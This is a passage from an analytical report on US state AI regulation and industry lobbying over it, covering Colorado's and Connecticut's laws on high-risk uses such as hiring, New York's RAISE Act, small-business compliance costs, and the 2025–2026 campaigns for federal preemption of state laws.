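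The Chamber's survey is more directly relevant. It found that 65 percent of small businesses worried about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws, and a third said they would use less AI if they had to comply with rules like Colorado's and California's. These answers show that the worry is widespread, but people do not predict very reliably how they will respond to a law they have not yet had to follow.

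Crenshaw and Richards also say that California's rule on automated decisions, together with new privacy and cybersecurity requirements, will cost a small business in the state nearly $16,000 a year. Engine, citing the California regulator's own estimates, reports that a startup would face tens of thousands of dollars in both initial and continuing costs, and says economists criticised these estimates as too low. Either sum would hurt a young company. But the $16,000 covers three sets of rules in one state, only one of which is about automated decisions, so it does not show how much of the cost comes from differences between states.

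The Chamber then applies the figure too broadly. It describes the cost as an "interstate innovation tax" on the 29.2 million small businesses outside California, and gives the example of a local coffee shop owner. California's rule does not apply to a coffee shop that does no business in the state. Even if the shop opened a branch there, the privacy act behind the rule would cover it only if its annual revenue exceeded roughly $26 million or it traded heavily in personal data.

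### Small firms

There is still good reason to expect small firms to pay more in proportion to their size, because having a lawyer read a statute costs about as much for a company of ten people as for one of ten thousand. Virginia's governor used this argument in 2025 when he vetoed a bill modelled on Colorado's, saying it would be especially hard on smaller firms without large compliance departments. According to Engine, Connecticut's chief innovation officer gave similar testimony against a bill in his state.

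Legislators can reduce the problem with exemptions, but do not always do so. The Illinois hiring law covers employers with as few as one employee. By contrast, the 2025 laws on advanced models in California and New York apply only to developers that use enormous amounts of computing power and meet a financial test, which excludes nearly all startups. CCIA criticised California's version for focusing on large developers, arguing that small companies can also build powerful and risky models. That may be true, but it is an awkward objection from an industry that asks legislators to protect small firms. Engine makes the better objection that rules for the largest models still affect the startups that build on them.

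A small business that buys a hiring tool can also leave much of the work to the vendor. Colorado requires the vendor to supply the information that employers need for their own disclosures. It also lets employers give advance notice by posting a prominent public notice. A vendor can spread the cost of its paperwork over all its customers. Vendors that handle personal data are used to this kind of work because they already deal with what TechNet calls "the current patchwork of state privacy laws". Woodrow Hartzog, the law professor who testified alongside CompTIA in 2015, said much the same about breach notification.

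A startup that builds an AI tool is in the hardest position because it has a vendor's duties and few customers to share the cost. The argument that differing state laws burden business is convincing for such firms but weak for a coffee shop. Nobody has yet published a good estimate of what the differences between states cost these startups.

### What the separate laws protect

Crenshaw and Richards count lost jobs and output but give no value to any harm that the laws might prevent, such as faulty software rejecting a qualified applicant. A trade group would have to estimate both costs and benefits to show that the costs are greater, so these figures are not enough, even if they are all correct.

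TechNet tries to avoid the comparison by arguing that the benefit is close to zero, because existing law already forbids discrimination by AI. TechNet is right that an employer cannot escape federal employment law by letting software make the decision, so the Illinois ban on discriminatory effects may add little in practice. But a state law that merely repeats an existing duty should also add little cost, apart from the lawyer's time and the risk of a second lawsuit.

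The duplication argument is weaker for notices and explanations. A rejected applicant who does not know that software scored her has little reason to suspect it of bias, and so may never use the rights she already has. Gluck and colleagues report that consumer and labour advocates make this case for disclosure, and that eight of the 2025 laws and regulations in their review require it. They leave open whether such notices will help people or go unread, as many privacy notices do.

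The comparison also depends on what would replace the state laws. Congress had passed no general AI law by June 2026, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Politicians in both parties and consumer groups feared that a ban on state regulation would leave AI companies with little or no oversight. A national law with the same protections would remove much of the cost of differing rules without reducing oversight. Blocking the state laws before passing such a law would save companies money immediately, but an applicant in Colorado would lose the right to an explanation and a human review, with no federal equivalent.

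## What the trade groups want instead, and how they pursued it

Trade groups that oppose a state AI bill usually propose something in its place. Their proposals are of three kinds:

- Enforce existing law. Civil rights and consumer protection laws already apply to a company that uses software, so legislators would add little or nothing specific to AI.
- Limit new duties to high-risk uses. States would write new rules, but only for AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or something equally important.
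- Let one federal law preempt the states. Congress would set the rules, and states could not add their own.

Only preemption directly addresses the differences between state laws. Even if all fifty states regulated high-risk uses, a company might still have to learn fifty definitions of "high-risk".

The four main groups have put their preferences in writing. The table draws on TechNet's *2026 State Policy Principles* (2026), the submissions that BSA (2024) and Chamber of Progress (2024) made to a Colorado Senate committee, a statement by CCIA (2025) on that year's state bills, and two joint letters that CCIA signed.

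| Group | Existing law | New duties for high-risk uses | Federal preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | Use it first; add powers only where it is "demonstrably inadequate" | Only where software alone makes an adverse decision | Wants a federal AI framework with uniform rules |
| CCIA | Agreed in a joint letter that Colorado's existing protections were "robust" | Wants "precise, risk-based" laws, but lists no uses | Signed a call for temporary preemption |
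| BSA | Did not offer it as an alternative in Colorado | Supports them for decisions on eligibility for jobs, housing, credit and similar | Did not raise it in Colorado; asked the state to match Connecticut's bill |
| Chamber of Progress | Strengthen state civil rights laws | Opposed Colorado's version | Did not raise it in Colorado |

TechNet and BSA both accept some duties for high-risk uses, but they differ widely on which tools those duties should cover. If software ranks job applicants and a recruiter then rejects everyone below tenth place, TechNet would exempt the software because a person made the decision. BSA did not object when Colorado's bill covered tools that were a "substantial factor" in a decision, as this software surely would be. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, told the same committee that vendors almost always describe their tools as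 aids to human judgement. If so, TechNet's limit would exempt most hiring software from new duties, and its position would amount to little more than enforcing existing law.

Chamber of Progress argued that a law aimed only at AI ignores discrimination that happens offline. It has a point, since a tenant rejected because of her race suffers the same wrong whether or not the landlord used software. But a stronger Colorado civil rights law could also add to the differences between state laws that national employers complain about.

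### Colorado's law and its Connecticut twin

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful bias in a system's results. Its sponsors tried to avoid a patchwork of state laws by advancing it alongside a Connecticut bill, SB 2. Amendments adopted in Connecticut appeared in the Colorado bill a week or two later.

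BSA welcomed much of Colorado's bill in its letter of 24 April 2024. It called the main sections on high-risk uses a "strong foundation" and praised the attorney general's exclusive power to enforce the law. It also praised the requirement for impact assessments, in which a company identifies a system's risks and records what it has done about them. But it asked Colorado to drop a duty to report discrimination to the attorney general and a section on general-purpose models. In both cases it pointed to the Connecticut text of the day before, and matching that text suited BSA because it would make Colorado's bill lighter.

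The Center for Democracy & Technology offered another reason for BSA's favourable view of the bill. Connecticut's AI working group had included four industry representatives and nobody from labour unions or civil rights groups. Key parts of the bill also matched, almost word for word, a model bill from Workday, a human resources software company and BSA member. The nonprofit wanted a stricter law, so it had reason to stress industry's influence, but the working group's membership is easy to check.

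Chamber of Progress did not want such a law. It asked the committee to oppose the bill, then urged Governor Jared Polis on 10 May to veto it (Chamber of Progress, 2024). It argued that the disclosure rules would expose business information to competitors and deter smaller platforms from experimenting. It did not complain in either document that state laws differed. Polis signed the bill anyway and published a statement of his concerns.

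On 24 May, 16 organisations wrote to thank him for those concerns and to ask for a task force in which they could press for amendments. CCIA, TechNet and Chamber of Progress signed, as did a hospital association and several lenders' and payments groups. BSA did not sign, nor did CompTIA, which had stopped lobbying four years earlier. In the letter, published as AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), the signers credited the sponsors with a "valiant attempt" to avoid a patchwork. But they called the paired process "confusing and unprecedented", because people in Colorado had to watch Connecticut to learn what their own bill would soon contain. They also objected that the bill had gone through the General Assembly in less than four weeks.

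The complaint about speed is fair. The complaint about the pairing is harder to reconcile with the groups' wish for uniform rules, because two legislatures can pass the same text only if at least one follows the other's work. Connecticut's bill, SB 2, had failed on 8 May after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. Lamont said that no single state should regulate AI and that states should act "as a collective", which is roughly what the two sets of sponsors had been attempting. The signers cited SB 2's failure as a reason to worry that Colorado would become an outlier.

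In August 2025 Colorado's legislature postponed the law by five months, to the end of June 2026, and CCIA (2025) wrote to Polis in support. A federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 while a lawsuit continued (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

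Besides the risk management programmes and impact assessments, the replacement drops the duty of care, according to the law firm Wiley's *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026). None of the groups got quite the law it had described:

- BSA had praised the impact assessments and risk programmes that disappeared.
- Chamber of Progress had objected chiefly to disclosure, which makes up much of what remains.
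- TechNet favours a "right to cure", and companies will usually have 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act. But the law also covers tools that merely influence a decision, which TechNet would exempt.

The 16 signers had asked for further talks and amendments, and they eventually got both the talks and a lighter law. The trade groups probably helped to weaken the law, but no document separates their influence from everyone else's. Polis had voiced doubts before the signers wrote to him in May 2024, though some of them had been lobbying legislators for weeks by then. The General Assembly acted after several task forces had met, according to a staff summary by Vivek (2026), in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*. Mondaq, a legal news site, attributes SB 26-189 to years of negotiation between advocates of more regulation and people worried about its cost.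 The court order came less than three weeks before the signing and may have sped up the process.

Connecticut tried again in 2026 with a broader bill, SB 5, and this time Lamont signed it. CCIA had opposed the bill at a hearing in March and asked him in May to veto it, warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

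Connecticut and Colorado ended up with fairly similar rules on hiring, though. Both laws apply to technology that "processes personal data and uses computation" to produce scores, rankings and similar output, and both require notice to applicants and information from the vendor. CCIA had a better case on the rest of Connecticut's law, which also covers companion chatbots, labels for AI-generated media and consent to paid AI subscriptions.

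### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, deals with different dangers, such as someone using a very capable model to develop a biological weapon. It puts duties on the few companies that build such models, not on employers or lenders.

On 12 May 2025 a coalition wrote to the legislature's leaders to oppose the bill. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025) names Chamber of Progress, BSA, CCIA, the trade group NetChoice and R Street, a free-market think tank, among the signers. They objected mainly to a "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime", which would require developers to guard against harm before releasing a model. CCIA, which later asked for a veto, preferred rules aimed at harmful conduct.

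Waiting for harm before acting is defensible for a biased hiring tool, because a court can compensate the applicant. It is much less convincing for a biological weapon made with the help of an AI model, because compensation would come too late for most of the victims and the person who used the model might be unable to pay.

BSA's signature is consistent with its position in Colorado, where it had accepted impact assessments but opposed the section on general-purpose models. It had argued that legislators should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, and the RAISE Act regulates the technology.

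The signers' argument about jurisdiction was better. In the text published by R Street (2025), they warned that the bill would apply to developers with no direct business ties to New York and make the state a "de facto national regulator". That is a real risk when a developer trains one model for the whole country.

The bill's sponsors replied in August that its requirements were feasible. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*, pointed out that Amazon, OpenAI, Microsoft (a BSA member) and dozens of other developers had voluntarily agreed to follow the European Union's code of practice for AI. This weakens any claim that such requirements are unworkable, but it does not address the objection that one state would be regulating the whole country.

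Legislators passed the bill on 12 June, a month after the coalition wrote, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025). An unsigned article, *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed a near-total rewrite that was friendlier to technology companies. It likens her changes to those California made to its own bill after large AI companies had commented on it.

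New York enacted the law in December 2025 under a title describing it as an AI transparency law, according to footnotes to a letter from the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans. The coalition failed to stop the bill, and CCIA did not get the veto it wanted. If Hochul did soften the text, the trade groups would share the credit with the AI Alliance, a separate body whose members include Meta and IBM, and with a well-funded political committee that also opposed the bill.

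### Preemption

After mixed results in the states, an obvious next step for the industry was to ask Congress to override state laws. The boldest proposal was a moratorium that would have barred states from making or enforcing AI laws for a fixed number of years. Its supporters attached it to President Trump's 2025 tax bill. The proposed ban shrank from ten years to five by the time of the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). Public Citizen, a consumer group, calculated that it would have blocked at least 200 state laws, on subjects from deepfakes to driverless vehicles.

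On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision blocking state AI laws. State legislators and attorneys general of both parties had campaigned against it, as Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) reports. In November Trump asked Congress to put a similar provision into the annual defence bill, and 36 attorneys general wrote to oppose that too, according to NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025).

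That month, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from companies adopting AI faster. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". It did not create a national standard or repeal any state law. EPIC, a privacy group, contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). ABC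 News reported that six months after the order, states were regulating AI more.

The next appeal to Congress came on 28 January 2026, in Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). More than 40 organisations signed it, most of them conservative or free-market groups. CCIA, NetChoice and the Consumer Technology Association were among the few trade associations that signed. TechNet, BSA, Chamber of Progress and CompTIA are not listed as signatories, so CCIA is the only one of the four main groups known to have signed all three joint letters, on Colorado, New York and preemption.

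The signers argued that a few states could set national policy for people who had no vote there, that companies would pass compliance costs on to consumers, and that startups would suffer most. They asked for a temporary ban on "certain" state laws while Congress wrote a lasting framework, but did not specify which laws the ban would cover or how long it would last. They said they did not want AI left unregulated, since existing laws would still apply.

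Congress then moved towards a narrower compromise. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They narrowed the preemption after seven weeks of comments and introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to their announcement on Capitol Releases. The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers would have to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department.

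As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in those areas. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would remain in force. CompTIA had resisted the same kind of floor in the debate on data breaches. Broadband Breakfast reports that the full revised text was still unpublished at the end of November, and that CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill in July.

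By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again in a House with a Democratic majority.

Even the July version would have left most of the patchwork in place. It targeted makers of the most advanced models, so a vendor of hiring software would still have faced different rules in Colorado, Illinois and Connecticut.

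The National Conference of State Legislatures, in its *Policy Directives and Resolutions* (2026), prepared for its July summit, "strongly opposes" preemption by Congress, federal agencies or the administration. It argues that states need to respond quickly as the technology changes and that preemption would damage public trust. It wants federal rules as a baseline that states can build on. It is close to the trade groups in favouring a "risk-based" approach and narrow federal expectations for high-risk uses. But it wants the government to require risk evaluations of the most advanced systems before release, the kind of duty that the coalition opposed in New York.

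This kind of baseline would not make state laws uniform. It could reduce the differences if most states accepted the federal rule without adding to it, but nothing would require them to. Companies that want certainty have good reason to prefer a federal law that states cannot exceed. People in stricter states would lose protections under such a law unless Congress matched the ones they already have.

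A moratorium without federal rules would not deliver the uniform standard either. It would leave companies with less to comply with by suspending AI-specific state laws, but general state laws on discrimination, consumer protection and negligence would remain in force. Those laws also differ from state to state, and courts in all 50 states would still decide how they apply to AI.

Congress can already write a federal AI law whenever it likes, though supporters of a short ban on state laws can argue that it would give Congress time to do so. A ban would also remove much of the industry's reason to accept audits or incident reports in exchange for relief from state laws. Congress never passed the single data breach law that CompTIA wanted, which is a discouraging precedent. If an AI moratorium expired with no federal law in place, the states could resume legislating, and the patchwork would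 return.
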